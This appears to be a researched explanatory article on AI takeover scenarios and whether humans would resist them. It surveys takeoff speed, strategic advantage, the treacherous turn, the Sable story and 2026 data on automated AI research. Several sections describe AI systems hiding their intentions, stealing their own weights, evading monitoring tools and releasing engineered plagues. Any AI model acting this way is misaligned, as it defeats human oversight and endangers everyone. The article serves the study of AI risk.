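# When could an AI takeover meet no human resistance? Takeoff speed, technological lead and unity of action

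## What does it mean for an AI takeover to meet no resistance?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most important decisions about the future. Philosophers and AI researchers have written many stories of how this could happen, and in surprisingly many of them people barely resist. Two sketches show the range.

In one, a company trains a system to do AI research, and the system is good at improving itself. Within days it surpasses its developers and then everyone else. It stays polite and helpful while it copies itself to machines its developers do not control and works out a plan. It then acts everywhere within an hour, and the staff on shift never find out what they should have switched off.

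In the other scenario, AI systems from many companies spread through the economy over several years, and some of them fail publicly. For example, a factory's system and an auditor's system falsify accounts together. Newspapers report it, engineers patch the systems, and a parliament bans one product but not another. When governments eventually try to remove AI systems from power grids and ministries, some of the systems try to stay in place. People fight them in court at first, and later perhaps with military force.

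In the second story, either side could win the fight. The first story has no fight because it assumes that AI capability rises very fast, that one system gains an overwhelming lead, and that the AI side acts as a single agent. Any one of these assumptions could be false while the other two are true.

### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence 6*, one of a series of notes for a reading group on the book, points out that duration limits how people can respond. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one. Over hours, they can rely only on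 preparations they have already made. In the fast case, Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," so a takeover could meet no resistance.

Other writers use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by economic growth instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects about a dozen definitions, compares his with Bostrom's, and the two barely overlap. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA says such a takeoff is "slow" only by comparison. So two people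 who disagree about "fast" and "slow" may have hours and decades in mind, or one year and four. Here, "fast takeoff" means a takeoff lasting minutes to days, as Bostrom defines it.

Speed also differs from smoothness. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend would have predicted. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures the size of such a jump in years of past progress. If a score has risen one point a year and a new system adds ten at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. CeSIA notes that a takeoff can be quick without such a jump, because a steep curve may still be predictable. A gradual takeoff has no sudden jump, and people widely use weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. It may still last only a few years, but it gives people experience with the weaker systems, which may matter more for resistance than how long the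 takeoff lasts.

Experts still disagree about which kind to expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists how fast AI capabilities will improve among the key questions that divide forecasters.

### What counts as resistance

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A world is unipolar if one AI system or project dominates it, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Resistance is organised human action, from a shutdown order to military force, meant to stop or reverse an AI's gain of control. One engineer's memo raising concerns is not resistance, though it may lead to it. Resistance would often start after a warning shot, which is a visible, survivable failure that shows people an AI system is dangerous.

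A takeover is resistance-free if no organised resistance forms before people lose control. This definition is difficult to apply because people may lose the ability to keep control well before they lose control itself. Later writing on takeover calls that earlier moment the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, whether or not they know it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date to worry about, and that it could fall years before any AI holds political power. He adds that people may also lose influence gradually over several years, with no single date marking the loss.

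A government might order a shutdown a month after the point of no return, while its own officials still run the country. The order would fail, and would count as futile resistance. If people revolt only once AI systems already make the decisions that matter, the takeover itself met no resistance, and the revolt is an attempt to undo it. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, the point of no return and the loss of control over these decisions fall on the same afternoon, so the distinction is hard to see. In a gradual takeoff, years may separate them, leaving people plenty of time to resist after they can no longer succeed.

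### Four ways for resistance to be absent

In the simplest case, nobody sees the threat. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, divides Bostrom's takeover story into stages. The AI meets no resistance during the covert preparation stage, when it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be well-disposed, and escapes human control if it needs to. It then acts openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who might object. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo released in 2025, is similar. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the scenario has a superintelligence outwit world leaders before it destroys humanity.

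People can also miss the threat while they are fighting each other. In a comment under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one faction on strategy or manipulating events behind the scenes. Millions of people would then be fighting without resisting the AI, so violence alone is weak evidence that resistance has formed.

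People might also see the threat too late to resist. A fast takeoff almost guarantees this, but a slower one can still outpace institutions. Legislatures need months to years for most things, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle major challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to. On that view, a takeoff of a year or two might leave too little time to negotiate a treaty, but an operator would still have time to cut the power. "Too late" therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of response.

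Sometimes people see the danger in good time and still cannot organise. Kokotajlo's examples of the point of no return are mostly of this sort:

- A laboratory has a superhuman system still under confinement and does not know how to make its goals safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and nobody has time to convince them of the risk.
- Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
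- AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects no longer take in warnings about AI, even though the systems are not very capable at anything else.

In all of these examples, somebody knows what is happening, but people don't act together to stop it. The second and third examples don't require a very capable AI.

Finally, people may not want to resist. The AI systems may make them richer or safer, or do the work better, so handing over one more decision looks sensible each time. This case is the hardest to judge because some of the consent may be manufactured. If the systems also shape the news, people who approve of them might object if they knew more, and the case then belongs at least partly with the unseen threats. A rough test is whether the same people would still approve if they had an accurate account. If they would, it is less obvious that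 the outcome is a takeover as defined above, since that definition requires goals people would not endorse. In a troubling intermediate case, people approve of each step but would reject the end result.

All four could easily occur in the same world. Ministers might be unaware of the danger and shareholders content, while the researchers who understand it cannot get anyone to listen. Some people's inaction also matters more than others'. In the one-laboratory story, only the few people able to cut the power have to fail to do so, whereas a takeover by systems spread across the economy has to get past large numbers of people in many countries.

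### Winning a fight and avoiding one

Writers on takeover often treat the question of resistance as settled once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom uses this term for a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough for "complete world domination". Kaj Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though not necessarily to rule the world. An AI with only a major strategic advantage could cause a catastrophe and still face a large, angry and functioning opposition afterwards.

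But even a decisive advantage implies only that people would lose if they resisted. Whether they resist depends on what they know and believe, and they may well misjudge their chances or fight without expecting to win. Commenters under Grace's notes on the idea offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples, but disagreed over whether the Spaniards' advantage was decisive, given the diseases, hostages and local allies involved. Either way, the conquests involved wars, so even if the advantage was decisive in Bostrom's sense, it did not prevent resistance.

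People might also never resist an AI they could have stopped. If they hand over authority willingly, the AI needs no military or technical advantage to get it. For anyone trying to prevent a takeover, this problem is quite different from a hopeless fight, because people could have stopped the AI by objecting in time.

People might resist a takeover even if they were bound to fail, so a scenario in which no resistance forms needs a further explanation. The three usual ones are secrecy, speed of action and human consent. If the AI acts in secret, people don't learn that they have an opponent. If it acts fast enough, they have no time to respond between learning this and losing. If they consent to the takeover, they have no motive to resist.

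An AI's takeoff speed does not determine how quickly it could act against humans. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* describes an AI whose ability in biological warfare beats human defences, but which is otherwise only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy the facilities people have abandoned. This does not require a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it does require that nobody interferes with the preparations and that the plagues disrupt society faster than people can trace them and respond. Sotala also points out that an AI that depends on human-run power plants cannot safely destroy the society that runs them. It would have to build replacements first, and factories are harder to hide than plans. A system might therefore need years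 of fairly visible construction even if it gained its abilities in a day. It might also strike within an hour after gaining its abilities over years.

An AI with a decisive advantage might still take over openly. One argument for expecting secrecy is that a system clever enough to win would be clever enough to hide. An AI that can win quietly also has reason to do so, since even a doomed defence may damage things it wants. But as its advantage grows, it has less to fear and so gains less from concealment. People might then see exactly what is happening and fight uselessly. They might also give up, in which case the advantage would have prevented resistance, but only because people recognised it and preferred surrender.

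### Seven stories side by side

In 2021 two researchers compared seven prominent takeover scenarios and argued that speed, the number of AI systems that take over, and alignment are enough to tell them apart. Alignment here covers what goals the systems pursue and where the fault arose. The fault is outer misalignment if the training objective itself rewards something other than what people want, and inner misalignment if the system ends up with a goal that differs from its training objective. The researchers use "fast" for any sudden jump in capability, including one that takes several months, which Bostrom would call moderate.

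The scenarios come from Bostrom, Christiano, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The first three columns below follow the comparison. The last column is a separate interpretation of the scenarios, and several of its entries are open to dispute.

| Scenario | Speed | AI systems that take over | What becomes of resistance (this reference's own reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic story from *Superintelligence* | Sudden jump | One | None forms; the system wins before people can react |
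| Flash Economy (Critch) | Sudden jump, over several months | Several | Prosperity discourages it in the first year; by the second it is futile |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Some people warn, but most see no moment or reason to organise |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | People patch each failure; those who finally try to stop the systems lose |
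| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Objections arise early, but economic interests keep them weak until too late |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Disasters provoke responses, which fail in a wider crisis |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Gradual, though much faster than today | One, which outgrows its rivals | Forms and fails; the leader defeats all opposition |

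The brain in a box is the only scenario in which speed alone explains the lack of resistance. In a follow-up, the same researchers observed that gradual scenarios depend instead on an ineffective human response that lasts for years. They therefore also compared the scenarios on the crucial decisions people make, the competitive pressure to keep deploying AI, the abilities the systems need to take over, and how far short-term fixes can correct misaligned behaviour. Scenarios with less capable AI require more human failure. In the brain in a box, competitive pressure after deployment hardly matters, because nobody gets to make a second decision. In the Production Web, it has to be very strong to keep people deploying the systems through years of obvious trouble.

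The comparison cites an August 2020 survey in which 75 of 135 invited AI safety and governance researchers divided probability among different scenarios, assuming that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave about 16 per cent to the superintelligence scenario (the brain in a box), 18 per cent to part 1 of "What failure looks like" and 16 per cent to part 2. They gave 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and the remaining quarter to other scenarios.

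These figures predate ChatGPT by more than two years. The respondents' median self-rated confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Their answers varied widely, and 69 per cent said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The survey also did not ask about resistance. Still, respondents on average gave slightly more weight to Christiano's first scenario, where people mostly go along, than to the sudden victory of a single machine. If the reading in the table is right, these researchers already took seriously a takeover that people had ample time to resist.

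## How would a sudden rise in capability prevent resistance?

Bostrom divides the brain-in-a-box story into four phases:

1. Before criticality, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. During recursive self-improvement, the AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in its own abilities.
3. During covert preparation, it plans its takeover and, if necessary, escapes, while appearing harmless.
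4. During open action, it carries out the plan in full view.

By the third phase the AI may have some or all of six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers. *Superintelligence 8* lists them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is far more skilled in that area than the rest of civilisation combined. It doesn't need all six at the start, because it can use some to acquire the others. An AI that is very good at AI research, for example, could build its own social skills.

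With such an advantage, the AI could prepare a takeover and leave few traces. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which take the request for a routine order. It then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom warns against fixing on the details but concludes that one compliant accomplice would probably be enough.

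People could try to stop the AI in any of the four phases, but different people would have to act in each:

| Phase | What people could do | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Before criticality | Ban or delay the project, or agree in advance when to stop it | The system is weak and useful, and nobody can point to an opponent |
| Self-improvement | Operators halt the run or cut the power | Only a few people can see what is happening, perhaps for only a few hours |
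| Covert preparation | Security staff, police and laboratories trace the AI's copies, money and orders | The AI behaves well, so nobody is looking |
| Open action | Anyone can sabotage machines or use force | The AI has already prepared for this, or has killed its opponents first |

The AI stops hiding in the fourth phase. Bostrom suggests that if it were sure of its own safety, it might destroy people's habitat without attacking them directly, by covering the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres within days or weeks. Everyone would notice, and many would presumably fight, but it would be too late to stop the AI. To succeed, people would have to resist during the first three phases, when they have the least reason to organise.

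*Superintelligence* argues that a badly aligned AI that cannot yet win may hide its intentions until it is too strong for anyone to resist. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour is then poor evidence of good goals, since an AI waiting for its chance would behave just as well. Longer testing would not help much if the testers only watched behaviour. The argument depends on the AI learning to hide its intentions before it does anything alarming, and a weak system might slip or act too early.

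Bostrom also assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. He points to the great power that humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might compare with people as an elephant does with a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable dominance. If Davis is right, the second phase could be very fast and the AI could still depend on years of ordinary work in the world.

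### Warning time and response time

In a simple model of the effect of speed, people can resist in time only if their response time is shorter than the warning time. The warning time runs from the first sign they could recognise to the point of no return. The response time is how long they need to recognise the sign, agree on what to do, and do it.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials need 20 days to recognise a danger, 30 to agree on a shutdown and 10 to carry it out, so that R is 60 days.

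- With a warning of 5 days, the officials are still working out what the sign means when they lose the ability to stop the system. They would have to respond more than twelve times faster.
- With a warning of 60 days, they finish the shutdown just as it stops being useful. A few days gained or lost at any step would decide the outcome.
- With a warning of 700 days, they have 640 days to spare. They could make eleven full attempts, one after another, and learn from each.

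R is much shorter for an engineer who can cut the power than for governments negotiating a treaty, and preparation can also shorten it. If the officials had decided beforehand which test result would trigger a shutdown, they could skip the 30 days of argument, which would cut R to 30 days. That would still be too slow for a 5-day warning, but it would leave 30 days to spare with a 60-day warning.

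A timely response can still fail, for instance because nobody knows where the copies are. Sometimes people don't respond at all. In Kokotajlo's example, they recognise the danger but never agree to act because the AI systems are too profitable to slow down, so R has no upper limit and no warning is long enough.

The model can also distinguish futile resistance from no resistance. Let L be the time from the first sign to the actual loss of control, which is never shorter than W. If R falls between W and L, people organise while they still hold power, but too late to keep it. If R is longer than L, nobody resists. For example, suppose R is 60 days and W is 5. If people also lose control on day 5, there is no resistance. If they keep formal control until day 400, they resist on day 60 and fail.

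### Three kinds of speed

"Fast" can describe how quickly AI capability grows, how far a new system's capability exceeds the trend, or how quickly an AI acts once it begins to act openly. These affect W and R differently.

A rapid rise in capability leaves less time for warning signs to appear. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, and can win as soon as it gets there, people have at most a week from the start of the takeoff to notice and resist.

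A jump in capability above the trend deprives people of the warnings they would have had from slightly weaker systems. It also lengthens R, because officials who expected a modest improvement have no plan for a larger one.

The speed of an AI's final action matters most when that action is the first recognisable sign of a takeover. A strike that takes an hour gives people an hour's warning if the AI has hidden everything until then. Its speed matters much less if people discovered the AI's plans two years earlier.

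A fast takeoff is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a short warning. If an AI became superhuman in a week but then had to build its own power stations, people might still have about 700 days' warning, provided they understood why it was building them. If an AI developed over ten years, exactly on trend, they might have an hour's warning.

### How secrecy shortens a slow takeover

The ten-year case depends on secrecy. If an AI works towards a takeover for ten years but hides its work until the last five days, W is 5 days, much as it would be in a takeoff lasting a week. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system does not age, so it can plan over periods that people hardly consider, and that it may do better with restraint than with a quick attack.

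But it would be hard to keep the plan secret for ten years. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody discovers it, independently of the other months. The AI would then have only about a 30 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 120) of going undetected for the full ten years. If the monthly risk were 5 per cent, that chance would drop to about 0.2 per cent. The real risk would change over time, and might fall as the AI got better at hiding or rise as people built better tools for finding it.

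This suggests that a sudden rise in capability, besides leaving people little time to react, could prevent resistance by shortening the period when the AI has something to hide but is not yet good at hiding it.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They spend three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable to show how this could happen.

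The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a scenario in which a company named Galvanic leaves its AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours overnight, on about 200,000 chips. Sable starts to pursue goals of its own, and its reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitoring tools cannot follow. It steals its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs a copy that nobody watches. It then gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people will turn to it for cures. It becomes a true superintelligence only after this, and then remakes the planet.

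Sable takes much longer than the AI in Bostrom's fast takeoff. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and that nobody suspects an AI even though the plague lasts for years. He finds this implausible, especially in a world that already has systems as capable as Sable.

In the story, the first signs come early enough for a response, but nobody ever fully recognises them. People fight the disease and probably the hackers, but they don't resist Sable, because they misread the evidence and then come to depend on the AI for help. The overnight run matters mostly because it lets Sable escape before Galvanic knows there is anything to contain.

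### Does the story need a discontinuity?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected that the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on fast takeoff, an assumption they hardly defend. She used the term for a rapid, sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability on most or all intellectual tasks, without specifying a number of hours. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that this makes sense only if earlier systems are so different that studying them teaches nothing useful, and that people get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. She added that recent progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to the resources used to train it.

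Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, answered her on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that Sable cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Molecular machines play no part in the takeover either.

In a comment under his reply, Collier wrote that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and now agreed it was inaccurate. But she still held that the story depends on "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems, because Sable acquires both the wish and the ability to escape in a single night.

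Other commenters disputed her reading of that night. One argued that earlier systems in the story had already had similar thoughts, and that Sable was the first able to act on them. Galvanic's engineers had also built it to reason in something other than human language. On this view, Sable's improvement is about as large as the step between recent generations of real models. Another commenter granted that the story contains a jump that breaks the monitoring tools, but thought the story didn't need one. An ordinary update might make the AI's reasoning unreadable to the monitoring tools without making the AI more capable.

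That variant largely settles the narrower question about the plot. The plot requires Galvanic to lose track of what Sable is thinking before it learns that Sable is dangerous. A leap in ability could cause this, but so could changes in how the system reasons or careless monitoring.

### Whether gradual progress gives people another chance

The wider dispute is about whether people could learn enough from weaker systems. Harms compares a superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Experience with spacecraft would be useful, but people would still have only one chance to deflect it. He thinks research on weaker systems also helps, but that success with them is probably easier and does not count as success with a system able to take over the world.

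Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, disagrees in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous change as a sudden one. By his reading of the trend, the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. An AI would then match a top human hacker some time before it matched a top team, and a team before a nation state. Along the way, people would see increasingly large accidents and would have better AI of their own for defence and research. For everyone to miss the danger, each generation of AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak considers very unlikely. He accepts that people might explain away the accidents, in which case they would have had many chances to respond and missed them all.

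The philosopher William MacAskill has made a similar criticism, that the book neglects the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use large amounts of AI labour to align each new generation. If so, R might shrink as AI improves, because AI would help people recognise dangers and test remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such help would be safe. According to Kraus, they think an AI able to solve the alignment problem independently would be too dangerous to trust.

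Yudkowsky replied under Barak's essay that continuous progress does not remove the gap he is worried about, between conditions where people can learn from a failure and conditions where "failure kills the observer". The methods people develop under the first conditions have to work under the second, however smooth the transition. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. Even a gradual climb would give people no warning, because the explosion is the first sign of danger.

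The ladder shows only that a smooth rise in capability does not guarantee a warning. AI development may not resemble the ladder, and Barak says that experience so far suggests it doesn't. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between AI that people can safely study and AI that could defeat them.

A commenter under Barak's essay described a case between these views, in which AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions at one level of capability but can take over only at a much higher one. People could study misbehaving systems below the first level, but those systems might differ in important ways from the ones that hide successfully. Between the two levels, visible failures would stop while the danger kept growing, and people might conclude that their safety methods were working. So even if capability grew gradually, as Barak describes, the warning could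 be short or missing.

For the takeover in the Sable story to meet no resistance, the AI must eventually be able to win, and people must fail to identify it as their opponent before then. This does not require an intelligence explosion, a large jump above the trend or a final attack lasting hours, but several particular failures all have to happen. Kraus notes that Galvanic could have taken the unreadable reasoning more seriously and guarded the weights better, and that the laboratories could have improved their own security. Biologists Collier spoke to also doubted that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow real-world experiments, which would give people more time to notice.

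The claim that everyone will certainly die requires people to fail in every likely version of events, including those where they have years of experience with slightly weaker systems. Collier's objection is strong on this point. She contrasts the book with *AI 2027*, where people lose for believable human reasons although they could have done better. A large enough jump in capability would make such reasons less important, because a few people at one company would have only one night to notice. Without the jump, many more people would have to keep making mistakes, or the AI would have to keep its secret for much longer.

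## How fast is takeoff likely to be?

Most estimates of takeoff speed depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do more of the research. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing runaway progress, so a feedback loop alone does not imply a fast takeoff. The loop also has to be strong enough to overcome whatever slows research down.

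### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research workforce. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, what happens next depends on how quickly the work gets harder:

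- If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, the workforce keeps up exactly, and every doubling takes 12 months.
- If each needs 1.5 times as much work, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then about 7, then about 5.
- If each needs three times as much work, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress fades.

Economists define the return to research as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. It equals 1 in the first case, about 1.7 in the second and about 0.6 in the third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily. AI might escape this pattern because AI systems can help do the research that improves them.

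The example leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to train systems to find out whether their ideas work, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million extra AI researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

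Progress may also be limited because AI helps with only some parts of the work. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, no researcher can more than double its speed. If AI makes one stage of training almost free, the other stages still cost as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the bottleneck.

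### A continuous takeoff that lasts months

Tom Davidson contributed much to the idea that takeoff could be continuous and still fast. He published a model of it in January 2023, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a long review of the model, the blog Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope has no sudden drop but nobody would want to try it.

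Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates that an AI that could do all human jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one that could do 20 per cent of them, measured by economic value. He thinks about 10,000 times is most likely. He then models how quickly developers would cross that gap as investors paid for bigger training runs and AI took over more of the research. The model includes a penalty for tasks that AI cannot do and that hold up everything else.

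In Davidson's central estimate, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them. Superintelligence follows 1 to 12 months later. Only the second period counts as takeoff in the sense used here, so takeoff lasts months in his estimate, and people get about three years of increasingly capable AI before it starts.

Davidson explains the speed with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that it will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI matches people. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer able to train such a system could also run about 100 million copies. Davidson concludes that these copies would complete the first doubling in about a month, assuming that 100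 million researchers can usefully work at the same time.

The reviewer found it hard to remove the explosion from the model by changing one setting at a time. It disappears if extra researchers barely speed up the work, or if tasks that AI cannot do hold up all the others. He thought both settings did not fit experience in real economies, though no real economy has had 100 million artificial researchers. The model's "conservative" settings also remove the explosion, even with those two inputs back at their usual values, so several cautious assumptions together can produce a much slower takeoff.

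Some of the model's inputs are now out of date. For example, Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. He also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute. Researchers at MIRI dispute this, because somebody might invent a new kind of AI that works much better than today's. Davidson's results are not evidence against that possibility, because his model leaves it out.

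*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought (Davidson 2025), considers what would happen if software research did stall. It separates the feedback loop in which AI improves software from two hardware loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which AI expands chip production. It argues that the hardware loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast. If so, a slow start would be weak evidence of a slow takeoff, though it would give people more time, and new chip factories are easy to notice.

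"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", another Forethought paper from that year, estimated how quickly AI research effort could grow. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it about 10-fold, which together would allow the number of AIs doing research to grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Forethought argues that if this growth continued after AI research effort matched that of humans, the world could make a century of technological progress in under a decade. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

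### What the measurements of 2026 show

By 2026 researchers could check parts of this story against data. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

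In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not give reliable measurements above that level. A jump from 16 hours to 60 could therefore look much like a small improvement, which made the measure unreliable for detecting a sudden takeoff just when it would have been most useful.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score, has not run out in this way. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently grown by 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the period. Growth sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. If AI had already started a runaway loop, the yearly gain should be increasing. But AI's help could be making up for a slowdown in research, so a steady gain doesn't show that AI contributes little.

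Anthropic's figures look more dramatic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, cites the company's report that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision. Five months earlier the figure was 1 per cent. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads", and it used its own models to rate the work. But it has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

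These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Even at 50 per cent, the speed-up would only be twofold. This calculation is crude, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, and because a quarter of the tasks may not take a quarter of the time. But it illustrates why most of the acceleration might come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks that delay the others.

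Reports of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that put the gain from Mythos Preview at roughly fourfold. They also cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. All three figures suggest that AI helps, but they don't show how much it speeds up research as a whole, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

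### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such figures into a test. They ask when AI progress would accelerate even if nobody added any more people or chips. Their answer depends on three quantities:

1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. They estimate how much more efficient algorithms raise capability. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index.
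3. They estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research.

To keep up the old pace without new people or chips, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and at that rate 7 points would less than double productivity. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

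Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and its conclusion is fragile. The September paper uses a higher return to research. According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, it cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. A return of 1.2 would lower the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' test to about 13 per cent per point, still above their estimate. A return of 1.9 would lower it to about 8 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. However, OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed but progress is no faster, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

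The September paper's best-known projection concerns a later stage, in which AI does all AI research. 董 reports that if returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This is consistent with a loop that is too weak today, because Cunningham and colleagues measure a world where people still do most of the work. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the September paper's researchers accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow the explosion or prevent it.

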